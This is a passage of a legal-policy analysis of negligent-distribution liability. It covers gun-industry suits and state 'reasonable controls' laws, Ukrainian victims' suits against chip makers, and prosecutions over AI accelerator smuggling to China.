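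Even a complete victory would affect only a small part of the trade. Mexico estimated that each of the five dealers was involved in trafficking between 55 and 822 guns a year. At the top of that range, the five together would account for about 4,100 guns, less than 1% of the half-million that Mexico said crossed the border annually. Márquez thought this was enough for the suit to go ahead, because a court order need only reduce the harm somewhat. A win might also make other dealers more careful. Just Security reports that about 83% of the crime guns found in Mexico trace back to small American retailers.

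The Arizona dealers asked Judge Márquez to pause Mexico's case against them while the Supreme Court considered the suit against the gun makers. She refused in January 2025 (Ingram, *Judge rebuffs effort to postpone Mexico's lawsuit vs. Arizona gun dealers*, 2025). After the makers won that June, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her government would continue the Arizona suit. AmmoLand's *Mexico Lost Big at SCOTUS & Now Pressing Ahead with Frivolous Lawsuit* (2025) dismissed that suit as an attack on small shops. The case was still at the evidence stage in July 2026, according to Mexico's foreign ministry in Vanguardia's *Está en fase de pruebas demanda contra armerías de EU por tráfico* (2026).

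## State laws that require gun companies to control their distribution

Mexico wanted judges to impose safeguards that, as Justice Jackson pointed out, legislatures had declined to require. But in July 2021 New York had become the first state to pass a law making careful distribution a specific duty of gun companies. At least nine other states have laws meant to fit the same federal exception, according to the New York Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), while the gun industry counts ten.

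### New York's two duties

The law applies to "gun industry members", meaning companies that make, sell, distribute, import or market guns, ammunition, magazines or accessories. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described the law's terms in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025).

Under the first duty, a company must not "knowingly or recklessly" create, maintain or contribute to a condition in New York that endangers public safety or health. A company breaches this duty only if its conduct is unlawful in itself or "unreasonable under all the circumstances", and the danger comes from how it makes, imports, sells or markets guns.

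Under the second, companies that make, import, market or sell guns in New York must "establish and utilize reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold, possessed or used unlawfully there. The law gives these examples:

- screening, security, inventory and other business practices that prevent theft
- practices that prevent sales to straw purchasers, traffickers, people who may not lawfully have guns, and people at risk of injuring themselves or others
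- measures that prevent false advertising and deceptive practices, and otherwise ensure compliance with the state's consumer-protection law

The list is open-ended and not very specific. Unlike Smith & Wesson's agreement in 2000, it doesn't specify how many pistols a customer may take home at once or what sales staff must know about straw purchasers. A shop can probably work out most of what it has to do. A manufacturer that sells only to wholesalers will find this harder, because the law doesn't specify whether it should demand trace reports from dealers, or how many traces should lead to a dealer's supply being cut off.

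A violation that harms the public is a public nuisance, even if the company never meant to cause harm. The attorney general, city lawyers, and any person or organisation the violation has damaged can sue. Letting private parties sue in this way appears to remove the rule on private plaintiffs that defeated the NAACP's suit.

The law also lets plaintiffs rely on the duty that New York's highest court refused to create in *Hamilton*. A legislature can add to the existing rules even though those judges were reluctant to, but it has to work within the PLCAA.

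### How the law fits the federal exception

The bill's sponsor called it "a 'predicate statute'", meaning that a suit over a violation of it could proceed under the predicate exception. The first duty it imposes is worded much like the criminal nuisance statute that New York City relied on when it lost in 2008, but applies specifically to gun companies. The law therefore falls into the clearest of the three categories in the 2008 ruling, statutes that expressly regulate firearms.

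A law may not qualify as a predicate even if it mentions guns. The District of Columbia had a law that made manufacturers and dealers of certain firearms pay for resulting injuries and deaths, however careful they had been. In 2008 the District's highest court held that this law could not serve as a predicate. The exception requires a company to have "violated" a statute, and a company cannot violate a law that only makes it liable for damages. New York's law avoids this problem because it sets standards of conduct that a company can breach.

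New York's law still doesn't fully match the federal exception, which requires a knowing violation that proximately caused the plaintiff's injury. New York's first duty also covers reckless conduct, and its second specifies no state of mind. Suppose a distributor suspects that one of its dealers is losing stock to thieves but keeps shipping without asking questions. It might well have broken New York's law recklessly, yet still be immune from a suit over a shooting with one of the stolen guns.

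### The Second Circuit upholds the law

The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF) and fourteen companies, including Glock, Beretta and Smith & Wesson, challenged the law in December 2021, before New York had used it against them. The Second Circuit therefore treated their case as a facial challenge, which requires showing that a law would be invalid in every possible application.

On July 10, 2025, the court ruled unanimously for New York. Judge Eunice Lee wrote that the law falls within the predicate exception because it expressly regulates firearms. The companies wanted to limit the exception to statutes with concrete commands, like the rules on sales records and illegal buyers that Congress gave as examples. Lee answered that Congress introduced those examples with the word "including", which normally means a list is incomplete.

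The court also rejected the argument based on the mismatch over knowledge and causation. Lee gave the example of a manufacturer that knowingly fails to run background checks and illegally sells a gun to someone who then commits a shooting. A victim could sue that manufacturer under New York's law and also satisfy the federal exception. Because one such case was enough to defeat a facial challenge, the court did not decide what would happen to a plaintiff who proved only recklessness.

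The companies also argued that New York was regulating business in other states. The law's reach outside New York matters because most of the state's crime guns came from elsewhere, according to the trace evidence in *Hamilton*, and controls on New York's own shops would have little effect on them. The court found that both duties require some connection with New York, and that every company in the case shipped guns or ammunition there. It left open whether the law could apply to a company that did business entirely outside the state.

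Judge Dennis Jacobs plainly disliked the law, writing that Congress had closed a door and did not mean for states to "jimmy a window". He still agreed with the result because at least some suits under the law could be lawful, and he expected gun companies to challenge particular suits later.

On June 15, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The docket in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026) lists no reasons and no dissent. The refusal leaves the Second Circuit's decision in force, but it is not a ruling on the merits and does not mean the justices agreed with that decision. They could still take up the same question in another case.

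New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called the Supreme Court's rejection of a challenge to the state's law "a massive victory" (Stempel, 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits against*). Plaintiffs had already begun to use the law, including survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo and the state attorney general, who sued sellers of untraceable "ghost guns", according to Everytown Law's *Victory for Gun Safety*. The outcome helps these plaintiffs, but each still has to prove that a particular company broke the law and overcome the federal immunity where it applies.

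### Does the law bypass Congress?

The National Shooting Sports Foundation's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) argued that New York had revived the suits Congress meant to stop. It said Congress objected to making gun companies pay for other people's crimes, whether the claim came from judges or from a statute. It also argued that the immunity would not protect anyone for long if a state could avoid the PLCAA by writing the old nuisance claim into a law about guns. When Andrew Cuomo, then governor, signed New York's bill, he said it would "right the wrong" that Congress had done.

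New York replied that Congress was worried about judges and juries expanding liability without a legislature's approval. In the act's findings, Congress objected to liability being expanded by a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury", and the predicate exception expressly preserves suits over violations of state statutes. Another exception, for companies convicted of supplying a gun for use in a crime, covers only state laws that are "comparable or identical" to a federal one. Congress put no such limit on the predicate exception.

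New York's argument is stronger, mainly because of the text. The Second Circuit rightly treated state officials' motives as irrelevant, though they may have wanted to undo the PLCAA. The gun companies in *Ileto v. Glock* had conceded that a statute explicitly and exclusively about guns would qualify. Justice Jackson's view of the PLCAA also helps New York, since a legislature has now imposed the duty.

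The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. The National Shooting Sports Foundation objected that a company could obey every specific gun law and still lose, because a court might decide afterwards that its controls had not been reasonable enough. The Second Circuit answered that the word "reasonable" is used throughout the law and that New York had given examples of reasonable controls. That is a good answer for a shop that ignores obvious straw purchasers, but it is much less help to a manufacturer deciding whether to cut off a dealer to which thirty guns have been traced.

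The federal word "knowingly" makes this worse. Its meaning is clear enough for a sale to an illegal buyer, but less clear when the law requires reasonable controls. If a company only has to know which controls it lacks, almost any company could be liable once a jury found its controls inadequate. If it must also know that its controls are unreasonable, few plaintiffs will be able to prove that it did. Judge Jacobs thought a predicate statute should give enough notice to allow "compliance with confidence". By April 2026, none of New York's own appeals courts had interpreted the law, so companies had little guidance.

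Legislatures could reduce the problem by requiring specific steps, such as limiting multiple sales or acting on trace reports, but traffickers can adapt to a fixed list. A state writing similar rules for compute suppliers would face the same choice, although the federal immunity for gun companies would not constrain it.

### New Jersey and the problem of when to sue

In 2022, New Jersey passed a law that, like New York's, forbids gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to a public nuisance. It also requires them to adopt "reasonable controls" over the manufacture, sale, distribution, importing and marketing of their products.

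The NSSF sued over New Jersey's law almost immediately and won an order blocking enforcement against its members. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation* (2023), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, threw the case out because the state had not yet tried to enforce the law against anyone.

New Jersey then began suing companies, including two Pennsylvania sellers of ghost-gun kits, a Montville shop that allegedly failed to secure guns that were later stolen, and Glock (Janoski, 2026, *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*). The NSSF went back to court, and this time the trial judge, Zahid Quraishi, accepted that it had standing. He still refused to hear the case, because New Jersey's suit against Glock was still under way in state court. Under the *Younger* doctrine, named after *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts generally stay out of disputes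 that a state court is already handling.

The Third Circuit reversed Quraishi on September 8, 2026. The doctrine applies only if the federal plaintiff is also a party to the state case, and the NSSF was not, although its member Glock was. New Jersey warned that a ruling for the NSSF would give Glock a complete defence in state court. The judges replied that any successful federal challenge to a state law has that effect on cases brought under it (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Third Circuit Issues Major Ruling About New Jersey Law Targeting Gun Industry*).

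The Third Circuit judges also thought New Jersey's position would leave the NSSF with no time when it could sue. Before the state enforced the law, the group would lack standing, and afterwards it could not interfere with the state. The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026), a press release from the trade group, quotes the court calling this a "Catch-22".

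The Third Circuit sent back to the trial court, undecided, the questions of whether the PLCAA or the Constitution invalidates New Jersey's law, though the law professor Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, thinks the state now faces "a possible reckoning". The judges had shown some interest in those questions at the hearing in June, when they asked what "unreasonable" conduct would include, according to Woolston (2026), in *3rd Circ. Asks NJ To Define 'Unreasonable' Gunmaker Conduct*. The trial court will also have real enforcement suits to consider, which the Second Circuit did not.

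Bloomberg Law's *Court Abstains From Gun Groups’ Suit Over Maryland Nuisance Law* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the NSSF's challenge to that state's law because of a similar case in state court. The NSSF has appealed.

### The suits against Glock

The Maryland case was also against Glock. Several states object that people can easily convert the company's pistols into machine guns with a small illegal part, often called a "Glock switch", that keeps the pistol firing for as long as the user holds the trigger. New Jersey sued in December 2024, and Minnesota has a suit pending. In October 2026, Delaware accused Glock of knowingly designing, marketing and selling pistols that are easy to convert (Seagraves 2026, *Delaware attorney general files lawsuit against Glock over converted handguns*).

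These suits concern the pistol's design at least as much as its distribution. The PLCAA's exception for defective products is little help when the shooting was a deliberate crime, so the states need the predicate exception. Because New Jersey's law requires reasonable controls over manufacturing as well as sales, the state can argue that Glock broke it by continuing to sell a pistol it knew was easy to convert.

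New Jersey has a statute that requires gun companies to control their distribution, although it does not specifically require manufacturers to make their pistols hard to convert. Mexico had no such statute to support its complaint about removable serial numbers.

The NSSF argues that Glock lawfully sells well-designed pistols and that criminals alter them with parts they are not allowed to own. It also accuses New Jersey of breaking a promise, because the state had told the Third Circuit that it would sue only over a company's own misconduct. New Jersey can reply that the pistol's design is Glock's own conduct. It would still have to connect that design to the harm, which occurs only after someone obtains the pistol, buys an illegal switch, fits it and uses the gun. A shooter with an unconverted pistol might also have hurt many of the same people.

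Switches are almost certainly common in some places. On November 16, 2026, the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced that detectives had seized nearly 1,000 of them (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 'Glock switch' machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*). The seizure suggests heavy demand for switches, but a court could not use it to determine whether a different pistol would have been practical, or how many shootings that pistol would have prevented.

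Connecticut took a more direct approach and banned pistols that people can "readily" convert to automatic fire. Glock sued over that too, arguing that the ban does not cover its pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. Evidently, even a more specific law can be challenged as vague, though the dispute is then limited to one feature of one product.

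### Do controls keep guns away from criminals?

All these laws assume that gun companies can reduce diversion by changing how they do business. The federal figures that the *Hamilton* court cited offer some support, since they link most traced crime guns to a small minority of dealers. If that pattern holds, changing those dealers' practices might make a large difference.

Raw counts of traced guns can mislead. Suppose police trace 50 of the 10,000 guns a large shop sells in a year, and 25 of the 500 a small shop sells. The large shop has twice as many traces, but a gun from the small shop is ten times as likely to be traced. Even that higher rate might reflect the neighbourhood rather than careless sales. A manufacturer or regulator would want to know how many guns each shop sold, how soon after sale police recovered them, and whether the same people bought them repeatedly. Trace data also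 omit crime guns that police never recover.

Better evidence comes from dealers that changed their behaviour. Daniel Webster, Jon Vernick and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied a Milwaukee shop that stopped selling small, cheap handguns in 1999, after publicity about how many of its guns police were tracing. They compared the guns police recovered before and after the change, focusing on those sold recently because a short gap between sale and recovery is a sign of trafficking. Far fewer of the shop's newly sold guns reached criminals after the change.

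The researchers also studied Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, which had sued dealers who sold guns to undercover officers posing as straw purchasers. They compared these cities with others and found a clear drop in new crime guns in Chicago, weaker evidence of a drop in Detroit and no clear change in Gary.

These results support the view that dealers' choices matter, but they have limits. One result comes from a single shop, which changed its policy while under unusual public scrutiny. In the three cities, the stings, lawsuits and news coverage came close together, so their effects are hard to separate. Even if fewer of the guns police recover are new, shootings may not have fallen, because criminals can turn to older or stolen guns. Webster also filed a brief supporting New York in the Second Circuit, which is a good reason to want other researchers to test his findings, though not a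 reason to reject them.

The studies also support some parts of New York's law better than others. They suggest that a dealer can reduce diversion by changing what it sells, and that the threat of being caught may make dealers more careful about straw purchases. Virginia's limit on multiple sales, which Judge Weinstein cited in the NAACP case, also suggests that changing how dealers sell guns can reduce diversion. None of this evidence directly shows that a manufacturer can get similar results by supervising dealers through its distributors. Smith & Wesson's agreement might have tested this, but no one enforced it.

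## Ukrainian victims' suits against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Mouser

The chip industry has no equivalent of the PLCAA, so people injured by a weapon that contains a company's chips can sue that company for ordinary negligence. They don't have to show a knowing violation or find a state law that fits a federal exception. In December 2025, dozens of Ukrainians brought such claims in Dallas against three chip makers and a distributor. A federal judge dismissed their case in July 2026 because they had not adequately alleged that the companies caused their injuries.

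The suits are about ordinary semiconductors, the kind used in cars, washing machines and factory equipment, not AI accelerators. But the plaintiffs allege negligent distribution, the same theory the *Hamilton* plaintiffs used against pistol makers.

### The five complaints

The plaintiffs filed five lawsuits in a Dallas county court on December 10, according to *Lawsuits*, by the legal journalist Curriden (2025). They sued Dallas-based Texas Instruments (TI), the chip makers AMD and Intel, and Mouser Electronics, a distributor in nearby Mansfield. Each suit sought more than $1 million, and together they covered five strikes between 2023 and 2025, according to Kohanets's *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*.

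The lead case, *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*, is about the attack on the Okhmatdyt children's hospital in Kyiv on July 8, 2024. Its plaintiffs include a doctor and a nurse. Two children on dialysis were also hurt and later received kidney transplants, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Lawsuits Claim Texas Chip Titans Fed Tech Into Russian Missiles* (2025). In another of the five attacks covered by the suits, Russia used Iranian-made drones that allegedly contained Intel and AMD parts. The rest involved KH-101 cruise missiles and Iskander ballistic missiles, Kyiv Post's *‘Willful Ignorance’* reported.

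The main claim is negligence. The plaintiffs say government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists had warned the companies for years that their chips were turning up in Russian and Iranian weapons, and that the companies still failed to screen their distributors properly. They also allege gross negligence, which in Texas means knowing about an extreme risk and being consciously indifferent to it. A finding of gross negligence can lead to punitive damages.

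*Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* (Belanger, 2025) reports one of the more concrete allegations, that the main check on bulk online orders was a box for the buyer to tick. A checkbox won't stop someone who is willing to set up a front company to buy chips for Russia. The buyer at Badger Guns also lied on a form, but the clerk could see the teenager standing next to him. A company that sells through a website can't see who is buying, but its staff can still look into who owns the buying company and whether the order makes sense for that company's business.

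The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had already criticised the industry on similar grounds. Its September 2024 report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, concluded that Intel, TI and Analog Devices had responded inadequately when outsiders traced their products to Russian weapons. The staff examined four chip makers and found that none audited all its distributors for export compliance every year. These findings are useful evidence that the companies were careless, but much weaker evidence that a particular distributor supplied the Russian army or that an audit would have caught it.

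The plaintiffs also argue that the companies entrusted "dangerous instrumentalities to a known violent actor". This is their weakest claim, and it has the same flaw as the Sandy Hook families' entrustment claim. Russia is a known violent actor, but the plaintiffs themselves say the chips reached it through third parties. The claim fits Mouser somewhat better, because the suits allege that chips passed through it to shell companies. The plaintiffs would still need to show that Mouser should have recognised those buyers as shell companies.

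The companies moved the suits to federal court within hours, and the court combined them into one case before Judge Sidney Fitzwater. The plaintiffs opposed the move at first but accepted it in February. According to *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (Curriden, 2026), their lawyer Mikal Watts said they had learned that the federal government had told TI, Intel and AMD that their practices did not comply with export law. He declined to describe the evidence. If he is right, those three companies would find it hard to say that nobody had warned them.

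### Whose chips were in the missiles?

Fitzwater heard arguments on May 19, 2026 over whether to dismiss the case. Tom Melsheimer, TI's lawyer, said the plaintiffs had described what the Russians did but not what the companies did wrong. He argued that the plaintiffs had to show both that the chips in these missiles came from these manufacturers and that the chips "got there through misconduct" (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*).

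The plaintiffs said that investigators had found the defendants' parts in the wreckage from the attacks. The companies answered that the complaints did not identify which semiconductors were in the specific weapons that hurt the plaintiffs. Melsheimer added that investigators had found chips from many manufacturers in Russian weapons, which in his view undermined the case against these four companies.

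That last argument is weaker for a missile than for a pistol. One company made the gun that wounded Stephen Fox, so evidence pointing to one manufacturer cleared the others. A missile contains parts from many companies, so finding another maker's chip in the wreckage does not make it less likely that TI's was there too. Several companies could each have supplied a part the missile needed. The plaintiffs still have to identify those parts, but they don't have to rule out every other manufacturer.

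The second point is harder for them. The companies pointed out in their written motion that Russia could legally buy many of these chips before the United States tightened its export rules in 2022 (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*). A missile fired in 2024 might contain a chip that a Russian firm lawfully bought in 2019, in which case better screening after the invasion would have made no difference.

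Markings on the chips can sometimes rule this out. In August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Russian Geran-4 drone over the Kyiv region. Ukrainian military intelligence found 2026 date codes on seven of its parts, including timing chips apparently made by the American company CTS, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Nobody stockpiled those parts before the war. But a date code doesn't show who bought the chip. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner says such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in other countries, and any of them might have deceived a reasonably careful seller.

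Melsheimer said his clients sold lawful products that reached Russian weapons "somehow — we don't know how". The plaintiffs would say that this ignorance is the problem, but it does not help them establish causation, because they, not the companies, have to prove how the chips got there.

### Does federal export law override the claims?

The companies also argued that federal export law preempts the suits, meaning that it overrides any conflicting state law. Ashley Aull, representing Intel, told Fitzwater that states had never regulated exports and had no power to. The companies wrote in their brief that a Texas verdict would punish alleged violations of federal rules that only the federal government may enforce, and would interfere with the President's ability to speak for the country "with one voice".

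There is some precedent for this. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that discouraged companies from doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions that Congress and the President had chosen. The Court ruled this way even though Massachusetts and the federal government both wanted to pressure the Burmese government.

The Ukrainians relied on the text of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of civilian goods with military uses. As they quoted it, the act does not limit "other administrative or judicial remedies" for violations. They went too far in saying that the act "expressly" permits state claims, because that clause does not mention state law. In 2000, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules preempted a suit over a missing airbag, even though the safety statute preserved common-law claims. Still, the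 plaintiffs have an advantage over people who sue gun makers, because Congress has passed nothing like the PLCAA for chips.

Robert Julian, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said the case "does not impact foreign policy at all". He then undercut that claim by invoking the 1994 agreement under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and told the judge that "all Texans" had promised through President Bill Clinton to protect Ukraine. The agreement did not oblige the United States to defend Ukraine by force, and it imposed no duties on chip companies.

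Fitzwater held that federal law does not preempt the claims. That seems right for a negligence claim based on sales that federal law already forbids, since a company can obey both state and federal law by refusing the sale. The answer is less clear if a jury requires more of companies than federal law does. For example, the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, might decide for diplomatic reasons to let companies keep supplying distributors in a friendly country, and a Texas jury might then find a company negligent for supplying one of them. The companies would have a stronger preemption argument in that case.

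Either side could use the federal government's enforcement record. A tabulation by the law firm Gibson Dunn, cited by YAC News, lists six corporate penalties for exports to Russia since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million. In the same period, the Commerce Department fined one company, Applied Materials, $252 million for exports to China. The companies could argue that the executive branch is entitled to go easy on Russian cases. Victims could answer that they have no way to hold anyone to account except by suing, and that a fine would not compensate them anyway.

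### The two-year limit

Texas gives people two years to sue over an injury or death. The companies said the plaintiffs had missed that deadline and had no plausible excuse. Dustin Dow, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that Texas courts have long suspended the deadline during war, and that his clients had been "living under an actual bombardment".

The deadline could have barred only claims over attacks before December 10, 2023. The plaintiffs sued seventeen months after the hospital attack, so their claims over that attack were on time.

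For any such claims, the plaintiffs also argued that the companies had hidden their wrongdoing. They said they could not have discovered it before September 2024, when the Senate subcommittee published its report and held hearings, and that the companies had misled the public until then. This argument is in tension with their claim that press reports and public advisories gave the companies plenty of warning, since the plaintiffs could have read the same reports. Their best answer is that a news story about chips in a missile shows where the chips ended up but gives little information about how a company screens its distributors.

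### "How do we know what ordinary care is?"

Julian told the judge that the export rules require companies to know their customers and look for red flags, and that the four companies had failed to use ordinary care. Fitzwater asked how a court could know what ordinary care was. Julian answered, "Expert testimony and common sense". He added that the products were dangerous commodities and that "if they were not dangerous, we would not be here".

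The first half of that answer is conventional, since juries routinely decide what a careful driver or surgeon would have done, often with the help of experts. They can also compare a company with its competitors, as the *Hamilton* jurors did. Here they could ask whether other chip sellers audited their distributors every year or checked unfamiliar buyers before filling a bulk order. Government guidance on suspicious exports would help too, although breaking an export rule does not by itself give a victim the right to sue.

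The second half of the argument is circular. Almost any product, even a screw, becomes dangerous once someone builds it into a missile. If ordinary chips count as dangerous for that reason, a court would have trouble explaining why chip makers owe special care and screw makers do not. A better argument is that these companies had specific warnings that Russia wanted their parts for weapons. That would justify extra checks on the parts Russia was known to be buying, without treating every microcontroller as dangerous.

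The companies also objected that Texas law does not require a business to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The same argument had worked for gun makers in New York. The plaintiffs compared their case to the opioid litigation, in which drug companies faced liability for ignoring red flags about where their pills were going. The comparison is fair, but opioid distributors had a specific federal duty to detect suspicious orders and report them to the government, which made it much easier to say what they should have done.

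### Dismissed for lack of causation

Fitzwater dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, ruling that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged cause in fact (Curriden 2026, *Judge*). They needed to allege facts suggesting that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, and that without it "the harm would not have occurred".

The second requirement is hard for someone injured by a missile to meet. Even if a distributor carelessly sold a TI chip that ended up in the weapon, Russia might have bought the same chip from another distributor or used a different chip. How easily it could have done so depends on the weapon. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in Russia's older Geran-2 drone, but American parts still accounted for more than 70% in two newer, jet-powered models (YAC News). A company whose chip is hard to replace would therefore have more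 trouble arguing that its carelessness made no difference.

A stronger complaint might identify a marked part from the wreckage of a particular strike, with a date code from after the invasion, and trace it to a sale that the company had good reason to refuse. Ukrainian prosecutors may be able to help identify the part, since they have catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components from Russian weapons. The companies and their distributors hold the sales records, and the plaintiffs may lose before they get to see them, as Mexico did. Fitzwater applied an ordinary rule of tort law, but it makes it difficult to sue a company whose products are hard to trace.

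Federal judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a complaint that lacks enough detail, and the Ukrainians could also appeal. News outlets do not appear to have reported either step by early December 2026, though the court's docket may show one. The plaintiffs have lost for now, but the companies lost their preemption argument, which would have protected them most broadly. If other judges also reject that argument, chip sellers will have to defeat these suits on their facts.

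### The Ubiquiti suit

In August 2026, another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes networking devices, over finished equipment rather than components. According to MLex's *Ubiquiti sued in US for allegedly supplying Russian war effort in Ukraine* (2026), they accuse the company of supporting the communications network that Russian forces use to hunt civilians with drones. The complaint, which their law firm DiCello Levitt published as *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), includes claims for negligent entrustment, public nuisance and defective design.

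Identifying the product may be easier than in the Dallas suits, because a branded radio link on a mast is easier to recognise than a chip recovered from a crater, and soldiers may capture a link intact. The plaintiffs would still have to connect the network to the drone that injured them.

The plaintiffs suing Ubiquiti filed in federal court in New York. If the judge applies New York law, Ubiquiti could cite *Hamilton* to argue that it has no duty to control what strangers do with its products. The nuisance claim would also have to meet the rule that defeated the NAACP, which requires plaintiffs to have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Someone maimed by a drone might well meet it. Some of the plaintiffs are suing because they have to live and travel under drone surveillance, and they could have more difficulty because a great many of their neighbours live under the same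 surveillance.

### Cisco v. Doe

Eight days before Fitzwater's ruling, the Supreme Court closed off most of another legal route for victims of foreign governments. The case, *Cisco v. Doe*, began in 2011, when members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the network-equipment company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed and helped maintain the Golden Shield, a surveillance system with features tailored to finding Falun Gong members, and that Chinese police used it to identify people they then detained and tortured.

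The plaintiffs relied on two federal statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain serious violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims of torture by foreign officials sue the individuals responsible, and the plaintiffs used it against two Cisco executives. Neither statute mentions accomplices. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed both claims anyway, partly because international tribunals had punished accomplices since the Nuremberg trials. Cisco argued that only Congress could let victims sue accomplices.

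On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cisco. Freshfields, a law firm that advises companies, wrote in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) that the decision removed a significant litigation risk for multinationals. From the other side, Batt (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that the ruling had "all but eliminated" both statutes as ways to hold technology companies accountable.

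The decision does not affect the Dallas plaintiffs' theory, because they sued under Texas law, which has its own rules on who can sue for negligence. The alternative, a claim under the 1789 statute that the chip makers aided Russian war crimes, would have fit the facts poorly. Cisco allegedly built a system for the people who abused it, while the chip makers sold standard parts to anyone who ordered them. Negligence is better suited to such sales because it does not require the company to have known who the eventual user was.

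State law is still not a complete substitute. When an injury happens abroad, an American court may apply the foreign country's law, which may be less generous to plaintiffs. The Dallas plaintiffs seem to have anticipated this, because they described their suits as about the companies' "own domestic conduct and omissions", meaning decisions made in the United States about whom to supply.

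## AI accelerators: resale, smuggling and what the chip seller can know

The Dallas case was about ordinary chips. An AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and anyone who buys thousands of them needs a data centre to run them, so the seller can find out much more about the buyer. Since 2022 American companies have needed a federal licence to send the most powerful accelerators to China. Smugglers have got around that rule by deceiving sellers, and prosecutors allege that people inside the selling companies sometimes helped.

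### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia and its main rival, AMD, pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their accelerators. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, typically eight to a machine. They sell the servers to cloud providers, AI developers and resellers, who may resell them. Nvidia can easily be two or three sales away from the company that uses its chips.

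Smuggling usually happens at these later sales. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares American prosecutions in which the alleged methods are much alike. A company that looks legitimate buys the equipment, someone changes the labels or packaging, and the goods travel to China through Southeast Asia. The buyer in a Tampa case was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and they looked valid because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time.

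### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The local prosecutor described Hsu's case as the first AI diversion case to result in a conviction.

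Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes one shipment. In November 2024 Hsu travelled from Houston to North Carolina to inspect the chips. He then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without the licence they needed. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped another 32 chips in Atlanta.

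The prosecutor told reporters that Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million had arrived by wire from companies and people with ties to China. A seller might not see a customer's bank transfers, but even though the buyer had a Texas address, it could have asked how such a small company would pay for the chips and where it planned to run them.

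### The Supermicro servers

A larger case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder, who was also a director and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

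Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

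As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

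In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

Asking about electricity might have exposed the fraud sooner. If each of the 2,107 machines had been an ordinary eight-accelerator server drawing about 10 kilowatts, they would have needed roughly 21 megawatts, before cooling. No storage warehouse has that much power. Some honest buyers store servers while they finish a data centre, but Supermicro could have asked to see an electricity contract, or asked for a few machines to be switched on.

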